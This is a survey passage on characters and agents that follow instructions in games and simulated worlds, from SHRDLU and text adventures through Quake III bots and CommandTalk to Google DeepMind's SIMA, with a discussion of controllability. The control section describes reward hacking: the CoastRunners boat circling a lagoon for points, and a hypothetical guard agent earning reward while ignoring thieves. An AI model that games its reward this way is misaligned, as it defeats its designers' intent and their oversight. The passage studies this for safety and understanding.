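# Following instructions in games and virtual worlds: from scripted characters to language-conditioned agents, and what this shows about controllable AI

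## What it means to control a character with words

In many games and simulated worlds, a person can direct a character with words. The player of a text adventure types "Will, go west". The user of a recent research agent types "go to the campfire" and watches a figure on the screen walk there. Programmers build such characters in two main ways. They can write out in advance every order the character accepts and the response to each, or they can train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, until it acts sensibly on sentences nobody listed beforehand. Trained agents have also drawn attention outside games, because some researchers think people can control an AI system that acts on plain instructions.

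### Basic terms

A non-player character (NPC) is a character in a game that the program controls, such as a shopkeeper, a sentry or a computer-run teammate. A formal command is an order drawn from a set or grammar that the developers defined in advance. A free-form instruction is an order in ordinary language, with no fixed list of permitted sentences. The same words can be either, depending on what the system accepts. "Go west" is a formal command in a text adventure, but a free-form instruction to an agent that would also accept "head towards the sunset". A formal system that takes typed orders needs a parser, a program that turns the typed sentence into a structure the rest of the system can execute.

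A policy is the rule that determines a character's next action based on what it has observed. A programmer can write one by hand ("if an enemy comes within ten metres, attack; otherwise stand still"), or a network can learn one from data.

An embodied agent perceives a physical or simulated world from a position in it and acts there. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes one such agent, SIMA, built at Google DeepMind. SIMA receives the picture on the screen and a sentence from the user, and it controls the keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) adds that an embodied agent must also learn from the consequences of its actions. A scripted NPC usually has an easier task, since its code can read the position of every object from the game's memory. SIMA controls the player's own character, so it is not strictly an NPC,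 but the two are comparable because in both cases a person gives the order and a program moves the character.

Grounding means linking words to the objects, properties and actions they refer to in the agent's world. Scripted and learned characters get these links from different sources.

### "Guard the red door" in a scripted game

Suppose a text adventure made with the authoring system Inform 7 is set in a castle with a red door, a blue door and a sentry called Will, and the player types "Will, guard the red door". The parser takes the name before the comma as the character addressed and compares the rest with the game's grammar. The comparison succeeds only if the game's author has defined an action called guarding and the castle contains an object that the player can call "red door". Otherwise, Will stays where he is.

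A sentence that fits the grammar can still fail. Inform first runs the action through any general rules that might block or replace it, and then checks whether the character consents. The default answer is no, and the program prints a line such as "Will has better things to do." To change the answer the author adds a persuasion rule, which for the castle would look like this:

`Persuasion rule for asking Will to try guarding the red door: persuasion succeeds.`

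The author can make the rule as narrow as that or broad enough to let everybody in the castle obey every order. A rule can also block an order and print a reason, or leave the decision to another rule. The game runs the handler, the code that carries out the order, only after the rules allow it. Will's handler might walk him to the door, turn him to face the corridor and have him challenge whoever approaches. That includes the king, unless the programmer has written an exception.

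Each new way of phrasing the order means more work for the author. The Inform 7 Handbook's *Giving Orders to Characters* includes a few lines of code that rewrite "tell Will to go west", or the same order with "ask" or "order", as "Will, go west", the form the parser accepts. "Watch the red door" and "don't let anyone through the red door" would each need a similar addition.

Action games have used much the same procedure. In the editing manual for the bots (computer-run players) in the shooting game *Quake III Arena*, Mr Elusive (2000) outlined how a bot handles a typed message. The program replaces synonyms with standard words, then compares the result with a list of templates. If a template matches, the bot performs the action. If none matches and the message is ordinary chat, the bot may look for a reply instead, so an order that matches no template can get a reply but no action.

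In a scripted game, the programmer does the grounding by attaching the label "red door" to a record in the program. The program identifies the door only by that label, so if an artist repainted the door blue on the screen, Will would still walk to it.

### The same order given to a learned agent

A learned agent has no handler for guarding. It has a language-conditioned policy, a learned policy that takes the instruction as one of its inputs, usually written

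π(action | observations, instruction).

The expression stands for the probability of each possible action, given what the agent has seen so far and the text it has received. If the current frame shows the red door on the left, the policy might give a probability of 0.7 to turning left, 0.2 to walking forward and 0.1 to all other actions combined. The program samples an action from these probabilities, the game produces a new frame, and the calculation runs again. Any guarding consists of a long series of key presses and mouse movements that an observer would describe with that word.

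Here the grounding has to be learned in training, because nothing in the input labels the door. The network must have learned that "red" goes with certain colours on the screen and "door" with certain shapes. If the artist repaints the door, the order no longer refers to anything, or it refers to some other red object. "Guard" is harder still, since no single picture shows guarding.

The probabilities add up to one for any text, and the formula has no way to reject an order. The agent therefore takes some action whether the text is "Guard the red door", a misspelt version of it or "forgive the red door". An agent can also act without an order. Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024), which announced SIMA, describes a control test with an agent that was given no language in training or in use. It behaved in an "appropriate but aimless manner", for example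 by gathering resources when the task was to walk somewhere.

The agent's output may also be to do nothing. The training data for *SIMA 2* included stretches without any key presses so that the agent would stay still after finishing a task. The agent can also ask the user a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. Both behaviors are learned, like the agent's other outputs. Will's refusal follows from a line of code that the author can point to, whereas a learned agent asks a question only if training has made that likely enough in the situation.

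A policy can take text as an input without the text affecting what it does. Given the same picture, the policy should assign different probabilities to its actions when the instruction is "guard the red door" than when it is "guard the blue door". If the castle had only one door, an agent that usually stands near doors would appear to obey even if it ignored the instruction.

### Two ways to train a policy

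In behavioural cloning, the network learns to predict what a human did in the same situation. The training data are recordings of people playing, cut into pieces that each contain an instruction, the frames the player saw and the keys the player pressed. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability that its policy π assigns to the human's actions, measured as the sum of log π(human's action | observations, instruction) over all the recordings. Abi Raad and colleagues trained SIMA mainly in this way. The network can learn guarding from recordings of people who guarded something when asked, so no one has to define it. The method gives the network less guidance in situations the recordings don't cover, for instance when a thief comes through the window and no recorded player ever faced one.

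Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The designer writes a function that returns a number after each step the agent takes, and the algorithm makes actions more likely when high totals tend to follow them. Learning can take many attempts, partly because the reward may come long after the action that earned it. For the castle, a designer might award one point for every second the agent spends within two metres of the red door. The agent could then earn every point by standing there facing the wall while thieves walked past. The designer can add a penalty for each thief who gets past, but the agent might then block the door against everyone, including the castle's owner.

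### The claim about control

The claim at issue is that an agent directed by language is easier to control than one that maximizes a fixed score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of a fixed score going wrong. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. An agent that only maximizes such a score cannot take the instruction "finish the race", so its makers would have to change the reward and train it again.

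The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the same boat race in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They propose leaving out the targets and giving a language agent the goal in English: "Try to win the race". Language agents are programs that repeatedly call a large language model and store their goals and plans as readable sentences. They argue that such an agent would have no reason to circle in the lagoon, because the language model's common sense already covers what winning a race involves. They infer this from the knowledge language models appear to have, and did not test a language agent in the race.

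Abi Raad and colleagues make a similar separation in their design choices for SIMA. They focus on following language instructions "rather than simply playing the games to maximize a win-rate", and they distinguish open-ended language from "simplified grammars or command sets". They present this as a choice about what to study, not as a result about safety, and they name greater controllability as an aim for future work.

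A much broader version of the claim concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) describes a developer who sincerely says its first AGI will be safe because "it will do what we tell it to". He thinks this plan is likely to be used and has many unsolved problems.

An agent that takes instructions may also have learned by maximizing a numerical reward, so the claim is not about behavioural cloning versus reinforcement learning. The agent in *SIMA 2* first learned from recordings, then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that each combined a starting point in a game, a written instruction and an automatic check of success. Some tasks carried extra rewards meant to improve controllability. The agent differs from the boat because its reward depended on the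 instruction, and because the user can give it a new instruction without retraining it.

Scripted characters complicate the claim, because a character like Will takes orders without maximizing any score. A learned agent may well be easier to direct than the boat but harder to direct than Will, so it should be compared with both.

### Three measures of comparison

Controllability is how far a person can get the agent to do what they ask, change course or stop. In the castle, a tester could send the agent to the red door, call out "no, the blue one" when it was halfway there, and later tell it to stop. Abi Raad and colleagues tested changes of course by giving SIMA one goal and then interrupting with another to see whether it switched. Telling an agent to stop is different from switching it off. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four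 agents the single goal of killing the game's dragon and could pause or end the run from outside at any time. They never had reason to, so the run doesn't show how the agents would have responded to a change of orders.

Evaluation means deciding whether the agent followed the instruction. In a scripted game, the program can check its own records to confirm that Will is at the door and his state is "guarding". Researchers use such records for learned agents where they have them. Commercial games seldom expose these records, so researchers write programs that look for on-screen text indicating the result, or ask people to watch videos and vote on whether the agent succeeded. "Guard the red door" is hard to evaluate with any of these methods because the task has no definite end. Someone has to decide how long the agent must stay, how far it may wander, and whether it has failed if no thief ever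 comes.

Predictability is how well a person can tell in advance what the agent will do in response to an instruction. It differs from controllability. A sentry who refuses every order is predictable but can't be controlled, while an agent that reliably reaches the red door when told to may take a route nobody expected, such as through a window. A programmer can predict much of what Will does by reading the handler. A learned agent's network can be inspected too, but few people could tell from its numbers that the agent will go through the window. The practical method is to give the order many times, in many castles, and count how often the agent does each thing.

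## SHRDLU, text adventures and early instructed agents, 1968 to 1991

From the late 1960s to about 1990, people who built characters that took typed orders mostly linked words to objects and actions by hand. The most ambitious early system, SHRDLU, is older than the text adventure. It moves toy blocks on a simulated table in response to English sentences. Terry Winograd wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1968–70, according to his web page *SHRDLU*.

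In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd (1971) had the user talk to a simulated robot with one hand and one eye. The program drew the hand on a display screen and, instead of using an eye, started with a list of every object on the table and its size, shape, colour and location. The user could give orders, ask questions and state new facts about this world, using a vocabulary of about 200 words. The program took between 5 and 20 seconds to process each sentence.

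### One command in the blocks world

Late in Winograd's published dialogue, the user types "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". Grammatically, this could mean that a blue pyramid already on a block should go in the box, or that a blue pyramid should go on a block already in the box.

The program first looks up each word in its dictionary, and then a parser groups the words into phrases. Whenever the parser completes a phrase, even if the rest of the sentence is still unparsed, it calls a second set of programs that work out what the phrase means and can check it against the list of objects on the table. "The blue pyramid on the block" fails this check because the blue pyramid isn't on a block. The parser therefore drops that reading and takes "the block in the box" as a phrase, which does match something. *Winograd's SHRDLU*, a summary of the 1972 version, explains that the parser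 returns the first reading that works rather than listing all the possible ones. If the pyramid had been on a block outside an empty box, the program would have responded to the same sentence by putting the pyramid in the box.

The meaning of the sentence is itself a small program, written in PLANNER, a language that Carl Hewitt designed for stating goals and ways to reach them. Put into English, it would look roughly like this:

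```
find X such that X is a pyramid and X is blue
find Y such that Y is a block and Y is in the box
make it true that X is on Y
```

The last line gives a goal but no movements. PLANNER tries to reach it by searching hand-written procedures about blocks, each of which achieves one kind of result and may set further goals. Putting X on Y requires a free space on Y and a hand that holds X, and holding X requires the hand to let go of anything else first. These smaller goals can add actions that the user's order doesn't mention. The user's first order was to pick up a big red block that had a green one on top of it, so the program found an empty spot on the table and moved the green block there before lifting the red one.

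SHRDLU handles pronouns in a similar way. In an earlier order, the user asked SHRDLU to look for a block "taller than the one you are holding" and then to "put it into the box". The dictionary entry for "one" includes a small program that searches earlier phrases for the noun that "one" replaces. "It" could mean the taller block or the block in the hand. SHRDLU chose the taller block, printed that assumption, and carried out the order without waiting for approval.

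SHRDLU stopped when it had no good basis for a choice. When the user typed "grasp the pyramid" with three pyramids on the table, the program replied that it didn't know which one the user meant and didn't move the hand. When the user asked how many things were "on top of" green cubes, it offered two numbered meanings, directly on the surface or anywhere above, and let the user pick.

### Explanations and new words

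SHRDLU also kept a record of its goals, so it could answer questions about its own actions. When the user asked why it had picked up a small green pyramid, it answered "to get rid of it". The user kept asking why, and SHRDLU explained that the pyramid was in the way on a red cube, which it had to put on a large green cube to build a stack. Its last answer was "because you asked me to". These answers gave the actual cause of each movement because they came from the same goals that had directed the hand. When the user asked why it had dropped a block that it had never dropped, SHRDLU answered that it couldn't explain an event that hadn't happened.

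A user could also teach SHRDLU new words. When the program rejected "steeple" as an unknown word, the user defined it as a stack with two green cubes and a pyramid. The order "build one" then worked, because the program could turn the definition into a goal. This made SHRDLU more flexible than a fixed list of commands, but the definition used only words and shapes that Winograd had already programmed. A user couldn't have taught it "paint" this way, because nothing in its world could change colour.

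### Text adventures

Text adventures brought typed orders to a much larger public and required less of the program. *Colossal Cave Adventure*, which Will Crowther wrote in the mid-1970s and Don Woods expanded in 1977, accepted orders of one or two words, such as "get lamp". *Zork*, which a group at MIT began in 1977, also accepted longer ones, such as "kill troll with sword". Members of that group helped found Infocom, which sold *Zork* for home computers.

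The parser in a text adventure looks for a verb, one or two objects and perhaps a preposition, then runs the handler for that combination. It doesn't need a planner. If a door is locked, the player has to work out that there is a key somewhere, find it and type the order to use it. If the program planned and carried out these steps in response to "go through the door", as SHRDLU did when it cleared away the green block, it would solve the puzzle for the player. The narrower design suited the games and needed little enough computing power to run on a home computer. The template-matching bots of *Quake III Arena* later used a similar design.

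### Six robots in *Suspended*

In most text adventures, the player gives orders to their own character. In Infocom's *Suspended* (1983), the player lies frozen underground and can act only by giving orders to six robots. The robots maintain a complex that controls a planet's weather, food and transport, and people on the surface keep dying until the machinery is back in balance.

The robots differ in what they perceive and what they can do. Iris can see but can't travel far. Waldo has six grasping arms and finds his way by sonar, Auda hears, Sensa detects vibrations, and Whiz looks things up in a library computer. Poet describes what he finds in odd metaphors. *Suspended (1983)* (2025), an article on the game's history, explains that the object-oriented design of Infocom's programming language made it easy to adapt the characters of *Deadline*, the company's earlier detective game, into robots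 the player controls.

An order begins with a robot's name, as in "Waldo, go to the Central Chamber". Waldo then walks one room per turn and reports when he arrives, and the player can direct the other five in the meantime. The player can halt him with "Waldo, stop" or redirect him by giving a new destination. Two robots can work on one object together if the order begins with "both". By the measure of controllability set out earlier, this is a good result for 1983, because the player can start, redirect and stop any of the robots, and the effect is the same every time.

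The player can't ask for something in words the game doesn't recognize. *Suspended* recognizes more than 600 words, about three times as many as SHRDLU, but many of them work only in particular combinations. Pranevich (2017), writing about his own attempt at the game, describes finding a broken robot that might have useful parts inside. He tried to open it, pull it and lift it, and nothing worked. The solution was a command specific to the game, which he found in the manual. The game contained an action that would have done what he wanted, but he could find the command only by guessing or looking it up. Players of text adventures call this problem "guess the verb".

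The game explains its parser within the story. The player's orders pass through three "Filtering Computers", which relay them to the robots and complain about words they don't know. The essay *1983* points out that this makes the distance between the player and the characters part of the plot.

### Homer, a submarine that makes plans

Time in *Suspended* advances only when the player types something, and nothing moves in SHRDLU's world unless the program moves it. Two research systems from 1990 took instructions in worlds that changed even when the system did nothing.

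*A basic agent* (Vere and Bickmore, 1990) describes Homer, a robot submarine in a two-dimensional "Seaworld" of piers, logs, mines and ships. Unlike SHRDLU, Homer initially knows the positions of only some objects. It notices others when they come within a 120-degree sector reaching 150 feet ahead, and it accepts whatever people tell it. It has a working vocabulary of about 800 words.

Homer translates an order into goals and passes them to a planner that reasons about dates and times. In one test the user, Tim, told it to drop a package at the barge the following Saturday at 9 p.m. Homer made a plan and waited. When Tim asked about the plan in advance, Homer answered that it would go to the pier at 8:56 p.m. to pick up the package. The experimenters then moved the barge and told Homer its new location. This broke an assumption in the plan, so the planner discarded the steps that depended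 on it and worked out new ones. On Saturday Homer delivered the package to the right place.

Homer also obeyed prohibitions. Steve, another user, sent it to the island and told it not to leave that day. When Tim asked for a photograph of a ship, the *Codfish*, Homer first replied "OK" and then, after failing to find a plan, "Sorry", without giving a reason. Tim asked again the next day and got the photograph.

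Vere and Bickmore argued that this kind of conversation would be useful for real autonomous vehicles, partly because people worry about such machines "running amok". An operator could ask a vehicle what it was going to do before it left, advise it on the way and question it afterwards. This is an early version of the argument that plain language makes a machine easier to control, and Homer's answers about Saturday are an example. New facts could make Homer replan, and new orders could add goals, but a user could not change or revoke a command after giving it, for example by saying "never mind the package". Players of *Suspended* had been able to do this seven years earlier.

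Homer couldn't obey the order "lose the log", because its definition of "lose" required that it not know where the log was. It could drop the log and swim away, but it would still remember the spot.

### Sonja, which treats instructions as advice

Homer took between ten seconds and several minutes to make a plan. In his MIT thesis *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (1990, published as a book in 1991), Chapman objected to this kind of planning for a world where monsters attack. His program Sonja plays *Amazon*, a video game in which a warrior explores a dungeon. Without any help, Sonja plays about as well as a competent beginner. A person watching can pause the game, type a suggestion and resume play.

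In Chapman's main example, the warrior is outside a room guarded by a ghost and a demon. One amulet lies beside her and two more are inside the room. The adviser types "Go in and get the amulet". Sonja rules out the nearby amulet, because getting it wouldn't require going in, and chooses the lower one inside. The ghost blocks the doorway, so Sonja kills it first, though the adviser hadn't mentioned it. While Sonja is shooting at the demon, the adviser types "Use a knife". Knives in *Amazon* can open locked doors or kill monsters. There is no locked door here, so Sonja throws the knife at the demon, then enters the room and turns towards the lower amulet. The adviser had meant the upper one and types "No, the other one!", and Sonja changes direction.

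At every moment, separate parts of Sonja propose activities that make sense in the current situation, such as fighting the ghost or walking to the doorway, and a network of rules chooses among them. An instruction sets one or more stored flags, each of which counts for or against a proposal. "Go in and get the amulet" sets one flag to look for the amulet, one to require that it be in the room, and one to pick it up. The flags stay set until Sonja has carried out the instruction, failed at it or rejected it.

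Chapman modelled this on videotapes of people giving each other advice during video games. On the tapes, a player who heard "Turn left!" when there was a wall to his left would wait for the next junction, and might ignore the advice for longer if an enemy started shooting at him there. Sonja likewise uses instructions to choose between reasonable options, but an instruction can't force an action. If an instruction refers to something that isn't there, Sonja prints a complaint such as "What demon?" and drops the instruction.

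This makes Sonja more sensible than a robot that walks into a wall when told to, but it also gives the adviser less control. An adviser with a good reason for an odd order can't insist on it if Sonja's proposals don't cover it. Sonja is also very rigid about wording. It has no parser, only a table of a few dozen instructions, and Chapman conceded that a menu could replace the typing. Sonja can interpret an instruction flexibly only after it has recognized the sentence. In the terms used here, these instructions are formal commands, even though they look like ordinary English.

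### Why the systems stayed in their worlds

All of these programs had unusually easy access to the things their users talked about. SHRDLU's blocks were entries in its own memory, so it could never mistake a red block for an orange one. When an object came into Homer's view, the simulation supplied its type, location, dimensions and colour. Sonja had the most realistic vision of the three research systems, but Chapman skipped the early stages of turning an image into edges and regions. He thought the link between words and blocks in SHRDLU was "a bit too easy", and admitted that a critic could perhaps say the same of Sonja.

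Adding to the programs was also slow. Vere and Bickmore chose a vocabulary of about 1,900 words for Homer but got fewer than half of them working, in a system of some 63,000 lines of code. They reported that adding one feature sometimes broke another, and that verbs such as "keep", "prevent" and "allow" almost needed a separate theory each. A person would want these verbs for giving orders to a guard, such as "Don't allow anyone through the red door".

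Winograd wrote in 1971 that SHRDLU's language programs didn't depend on any particular subject and had already been put to other uses. Vere and Bickmore quote the researcher David Waltz, who in 1982 called the system "nonportable and nonextensible". Winograd's breakdown of the program's memory suggests that each was partly right. The grammar and the general rules of meaning filled about 22,500 machine words, and someone moving to a new subject could in principle keep them. The dictionary and the knowledge of blocks filled another 16,500, for a 200-word vocabulary and one tabletop of toys, and much of that would have to be rewritten for every new world.

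Other researchers had trouble drawing lessons from SHRDLU partly because it mixed language processing with planning, according to *The problem with SHRDLU*, a lecture slide from the University of St Andrews. The same mixing let SHRDLU resolve the ambiguous sentence about the blue pyramid, because it could check what was on the table before it finished parsing.

Winograd later became a critic of the approach. In his thesis he had aimed for a grammar that would let a stranger type any reasonable sentence within the vocabulary and expect the program to understand it. He later recalled in an interview that AI researchers of the time built impressive but fragile demonstrations. Vendelø, in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd*, calls Winograd's early language research a milestone in artificial intelligence and notes that he later moved to the field of human-computer interaction.

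In the 1980s Winograd and Fernando Flores, a Chilean philosopher, wrote *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, which criticized the assumptions behind such programs. Chapman repeats one of their examples. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told "yes", but the only water is in the cells of an eggplant. The answer is true but useless to a thirsty person, though it could be an important warning to someone about to clean the refrigerator with a chemical that reacts violently with water. No dictionary definition of "water" could settle which answer is right, because that depends on why the person is asking. SHRDLU's users had few purposes beyond moving blocks and asking about them, so Winograd could write definitions to fit those purposes.

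## Scripted characters that take orders, 1995 to 2010

SHRDLU's hand moved only when somebody typed an order. Characters in the three-dimensional games and simulations of the 1990s had to fight, find their way and avoid obstacles even without orders. An order therefore usually arrived while a character was doing something else, and the programmer had to decide what the order could interrupt.

### How much a character should decide for itself

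Bruce Blumberg and Tinsley Galyean of the MIT Media Lab built animated creatures, including a virtual dog, that chose their own actions according to their needs and what they sensed. In their 1995 paper *Multi-Level Direction of Autonomous Creatures for Real-Time Virtual Environments*, they argued that complete independence was probably the wrong aim. They imagined an interactive children's story about the dog Lassie. The virtual dog might be convincing but ignore the child, or distract the child from something important to the story, and someone outside would then need to step in.

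They let a person or another program direct a creature at three levels. At the motivational level, the director changes a need, for example by making the dog hungry, and the dog looks for food. At the task level, the director gives a command such as "go to that tree", and the dog finds its own way there, walking around any building in its path. At the direct level, the director commands a specific movement, such as "wag your tail", and the dog has nothing to decide.

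Direct commands also come in three strengths. The strongest takes effect at once, regardless of what the dog's behaviour program has selected. A weaker kind waits until the end of the time step and runs only if the body parts it needs are free. The weakest suggests how to perform an action, such as "if you are going to walk, walk slowly", and the behaviour program may not follow it. Each movement locks the body parts it uses, so the dog can wag its tail while walking but can't walk and sit at the same time.

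Sonja, a game-playing program from 1990, treated all instructions as advice, but Blumberg and Galyean let the director choose how firmly to insist on a command. Their commands came through a programming interface rather than in English, but the same choice arises for any character that takes orders. "Guard the red door" is a task-level order, and the programmer still has to decide whether the sentry should leave the door when someone attacks him.

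### Three ways to write a character

A finite-state machine is a set of states, each with its own behaviour, and rules for moving between them. The character is in exactly one state at a time. A simple version of Will might have three:

```
GUARD:   stand at the door       thief in sight -> CHASE
CHASE:   run after the thief     thief caught or lost -> RETURN
RETURN:  walk back to the door   at the door -> GUARD
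```

A player's order is one more reason to change state. To make Will obey "follow me", the programmer adds a FOLLOW state and a rule leading to it from every state in which the order should work. If the programmer forgets to add the rule to CHASE, Will ignores the player while chasing a thief. A machine with *n* states has *n*(*n* − 1) possible transitions, or 6 for three states and 90 for ten. Few machines need them all, but the programmer has to think about each one. *GOAP*, a student report from the University of Amsterdam (Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Houtkooper, 2008), calls state machines simple and intuitive, but compares the transitions to "spaghetti code", programs with so many jumps that only their original programmer can follow them.

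A behaviour tree arranges behaviours by priority. The shooting game *Halo 2* (2004) made this design well known among game programmers. A small tree for Will could look like this:

```
1. If an enemy is within ten metres:
     a. if Will is badly hurt, take cover
     b. otherwise, attack
2. If the player has given an order, carry it out
3. Otherwise, patrol the corridor
```

Many times a second, the program starts at the top of the tree and runs the first branch whose condition is true. The branches don't refer to each other, so the programmer can add one without rewriting the rest. The player's order has one place in the tree, which determines what it can interrupt. In this tree the player can call Will away from his patrol but not out of a fight. If the programmer swapped the first two branches, Will would walk to the door while an enemy was attacking him.

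Game studios often wanted their own orders to have high priority. Verweij (2007), in *A hierarchically-layered multiplayer bot system for a first-person shooter*, a thesis from an internship at the studio Guerrilla, explains that a game's story scripts can give characters orders that outrank most of their independent behaviour. For example, a script can make a soldier wait even when he calculates that he should open a door and fire into the room, because players enjoy the fight more if they open the door themselves.

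The third method, goal-oriented action planning, uses a search to find the sequence of actions. The programmer gives each action its preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can start, and its effects, the facts that it makes true:

```
walk to the armoury:  no preconditions            -> Will is in the armoury
take a sword:         Will is in the armoury      -> Will is armed
walk to the door:     no preconditions            -> Will is at the door
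stand guard:          Will is armed, at the door  -> the door is guarded
```

Here the player's order supplies a goal, "the door is guarded". The planner finds that Will should go to the armoury, take a sword, walk to the door and stand guard. If he already has a sword, the planner skips the first two actions. A programmer can later add "borrow a spear from the cook" without changing anything else, because the planner will use the new action whenever it helps. SHRDLU had worked out missing steps in a similar way.

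The shooting game *F.E.A.R.* (2005) used a planner for its enemy soldiers. The method came from Shakey, an early robot at Stanford whose planning was slow and often failed because the real world differed from the robot's model of it. Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Houtkooper write that planning worked better in the game because the actions were few and abstract. "Move to area 103" succeeds if any route exists, while "move forward two units" can fail because of a small obstacle. They add that the designers controlled the game world, so they could make it match the planner's model.

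The player of *F.E.A.R.* fights these soldiers and can't give them orders, so their goals come from the program. The game also makes them look more capable than they are. The program plays a dying soldier's call for reinforcements only when they are already on their way, so a player watching would wrongly conclude that the soldier had summoned them.

### An order to a *Quake III* bot

The template-matching bots of *Quake III Arena* show in detail how a typed order affects a busy character. In his thesis, *The Quake III Arena Bot*, van Waveren (2001) documented the program he had written for the game. In its team modes, human players and bots exchange short typed messages. The thesis lists 17 kinds of command, such as to follow a teammate, get an item or defend a place, and five questions, such as "what are you doing?" In capture the flag, one of the team modes, each side tries to steal the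 other's flag from its base and bring it home.

Suppose a player called MrElusive types "Grunt defend the base for 10 minutes", and Grunt is a bot on his team. Replacing synonyms may leave this sentence unchanged, but in a message about nearby items "ra" and "red armor" would both become "Heavy Armor". The program then tries its templates in the order in which they appear in a file and uses the first that fits. In simplified notation, the one that fits here is:

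```
([sender]): [addressee] defend (the) [place] for [time]
```

The message must contain the fixed words, except for "the", which is optional. Each pair of square brackets stands for a variable, which takes whatever text lies between the fixed words. The sender is "MrElusive", the addressee "Grunt", the place "base" and the time "10 minutes". The template also labels the message as an order to defend something and has two flags to show that it names an addressee and a time.

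When the bot Grunt receives an order to defend a place, its program compares the addressee with the bot's own name. A second group of templates handles "everybody" and lists such as "Grunt and Hunter". A third group turns the time into a duration and also accepts "forever" and "for a while", whose meanings the programmer had to choose. The program then looks up the place and makes defending it the bot's long-term goal.

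Van Waveren describes the main decision program as very much like a finite-state machine. It has 11 states, including one each for fighting, chasing an enemy, retreating and pursuing a long-term goal. A player's order doesn't need its own state, because the long-term goal state can handle many different goals. The programmer can therefore add a new kind of order without adding transitions to the whole machine.

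The bot may take a long time to reach its goal. Van Waveren printed a log in which Grunt chose to fetch a rocket launcher 18.1 seconds into the game and picked it up at 62.7 seconds. In between, it collected other weapons, armour and health, retreated from an enemy three times, chased the enemy several times and killed it. Grunt had chosen this goal without an order, but a goal set by a player goes through the same network and can be delayed in similar ways.

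Some tasks take priority over an order. If a player tells the bot to accompany a teammate and it then picks up the enemy flag, it runs home with the flag first and reconsiders the order afterwards. In Blumberg and Galyean's terms, the bot accepts task-level orders only when it has nothing more urgent to do, and the player can't override this. Unlike Homer, the robot submarine of 1990, the bot has a command for cancelling orders. When the player types "Grunt dismissed", the bot goes back to choosing its own goals.

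The bot accepts the command "Grunt guard the railgun", where the railgun is a weapon at a fixed place on the map. A player might instead type "Grunt, don't let anyone near the railgun", which most people would take to mean much the same. The synonym list changes "don't" to "do not", but none of the templates that van Waveren prints covers the result. Without a match, the bot's goal stays the same and the player gets at most a chat reply. The reply comes from a keyword system that imitates ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chat program, which played a psychoanalyst by turning people's own words back on them.

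The command "Grunt guard the red door" would fail at a later step. The sentence has the right form, so the program stores "red door" in the place variable. It then searches for an item with that name, but a door isn't one of the items Grunt can defend.

The commands are also less like English than they appear. If a player tells a bot to patrol from the railgun to the rocket launcher to the red armor "and back", it walks in a loop, going straight from the armor to the railgun. An English speaker new to the game would probably expect it to retrace its steps past the rocket launcher, but for that, the player has to end the order with "and reverse".

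Van Waveren chose templates over a full parser because people type quickly in the middle of a fight, with spelling mistakes and slang, and he thought a parser would often fail on such sentences and take too long. The fixed phrases also gave people and bots a common set of orders. When a bot leads a team, it sends chat messages in the form the other bots accept, and its human teammates can read and follow them too.

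### Spoken orders to simulated troops

Developers of military simulations had a stronger reason to support ordinary speech, because their users were training to give orders to real troops. *CommandTalk* (Moore, Dowding and colleagues, 1997) described a system that let users talk to the units in ModSAF, a battlefield simulator. The team at SRI International, a research institute in California, first developed the system for the US Marine Corps.

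A user could create a tank platoon by saying "Create an M1 platoon designated Charlie 4 5", then give it a mission with several steps, such as advancing in a column to one checkpoint and then going on to another. The user started the mission by saying "Charlie 4 5, move out". As the tanks moved, the user could tell them to speed up, change formation or withdraw.

The user held down a button while speaking. A speech recognizer identified the most likely words, and a parser turned them into a representation of their literal meaning. Another program filled in missing details and translated the result into the simulator's formal commands. "Advance" became one command for tanks and a different one for infantry. If the user didn't name a unit, the program applied the order to the last unit addressed. If an order required a line and the user gave only a point, the program had the simulator draw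 a line through that point.

Speech recognizers of the time were accurate only if they had a limited set of sentences to choose from. SRI therefore wrote one grammar for the parser and automatically derived the recognizer's grammar from it, to limit the recognizer to sentences the parser could handle. The user could speak naturally within the grammar, but the recognizer could not correctly interpret an order outside it.

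Even this limited grammar could expand into an unmanageable number of rules. Each digit had features, such as whether it was zero and whether it was singular or plural, with at least 60 possible combinations. One rule allowed a map coordinate to consist of four digits. Writing a separate rule for every combination would have produced at least 60⁴ (about 13 million) rules, or 60⁸ (about 168 trillion) for eight-digit coordinates. The rule didn't depend on these features, so SRI's conversion program left them unspecified and needed only one rule for each length.

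A later version could hold a conversation about an order. In *The CommandTalk Spoken Dialogue System*, Stent, Dowding and colleagues give the example of a user who clicks on the map and says "Put Objective Golf here", then "I meant Objective Alpha". The program deleted Golf and created Alpha at the same spot. If an order could apply to either of two vehicles, the program asked which one the user meant. If a user sent a unit to an objective that didn't exist and then created the objective, the program offered to carry out the original order. The program handled these exchanges with 22 small state machines of one or two states each.

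These corrections gave CommandTalk users more control than *Quake III* players had. Both could cancel an order, but CommandTalk users could also have the program undo a completed one, at least when it only involved a point on a map. Users didn't always notice when the system had misunderstood them, even though it displayed an error message. SRI added a rising tone for a successful command and a falling tone for a failed one.

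There is little evidence of how well the system worked overall. It received the highest grade of any Marine Corps component in a 1995 military exercise, but Moore and colleagues don't report how many orders it interpreted correctly. Stent and colleagues wrote that a formal evaluation had been impossible because it would have required speakers who knew both military operations and ModSAF, and because the real exercises were classified, so the researchers couldn't collect data there. The shortage of data also affected the design. In *Building a Robust Dialogue System with Limited Data*, Goldwater, Bratt and colleagues explain that they developed the grammar from interviews with experts. The grammar therefore depended on how well those experts could predict what users would say.

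### A spoken-command sidekick

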